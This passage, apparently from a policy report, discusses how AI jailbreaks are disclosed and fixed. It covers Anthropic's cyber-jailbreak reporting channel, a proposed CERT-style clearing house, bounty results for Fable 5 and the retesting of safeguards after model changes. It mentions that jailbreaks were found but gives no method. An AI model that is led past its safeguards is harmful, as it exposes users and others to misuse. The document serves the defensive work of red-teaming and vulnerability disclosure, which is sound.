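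Anthropic already has more open rules for cyber jailbreaks than for biological ones. After the suspension of Fable 5, it set up a channel where anyone can report a cyber jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Reporters can warn other developers and publish the jailbreak at a time agreed with Anthropic, but they aren't paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference in rules to outside pressure. The timing makes this plausible, though Anthropic may also believe that publishing details of a biological jailbreak is more dangerous.

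Developers also decide for themselves how serious a reported problem is. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, even FAR.AI finds that companies listen but dispute the severity of what it reports and set their own timetable for fixing it. A developer that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to rate problems as less serious than they are. The new severity scales should make disagreements clearer in cybersecurity, but developers still do the rating.

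The two propose an independent clearing house, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, alert every affected developer at once and publish how long repairs took. Researchers from several American universities took a small step in this direction in July 2026 by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the CERT centre. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond.

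Participants in Fable 5's public bounty found two narrow jailbreaks before release, but they missed Amazon's method. It is harder to judge how much bounties improve safety after release, because developers don't routinely publish how many valid reports they receive or how long they take to fix the faults.

### Retesting after changes

When a developer fixes a problem found in testing, the model needs to be tested again. SecureBio was able to retest GPT-6.2 Astra after OpenAI corrected it, but AISI could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

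No developer can repeat every test after every change, because full expert red-teaming can take several weeks and changing a model's standing instructions can take minutes. Developers could instead run automated tests after each small change and bring the experts back when a model gets a new tool or classifier. Their published policies are often vague about when they will retest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's statement that it may update its safeguards "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and calls for more detail about what would make an update necessary. A usable rule would specify the trigger, such as a certain number of successful attacks in a month, and the tests the developer must then repeat.
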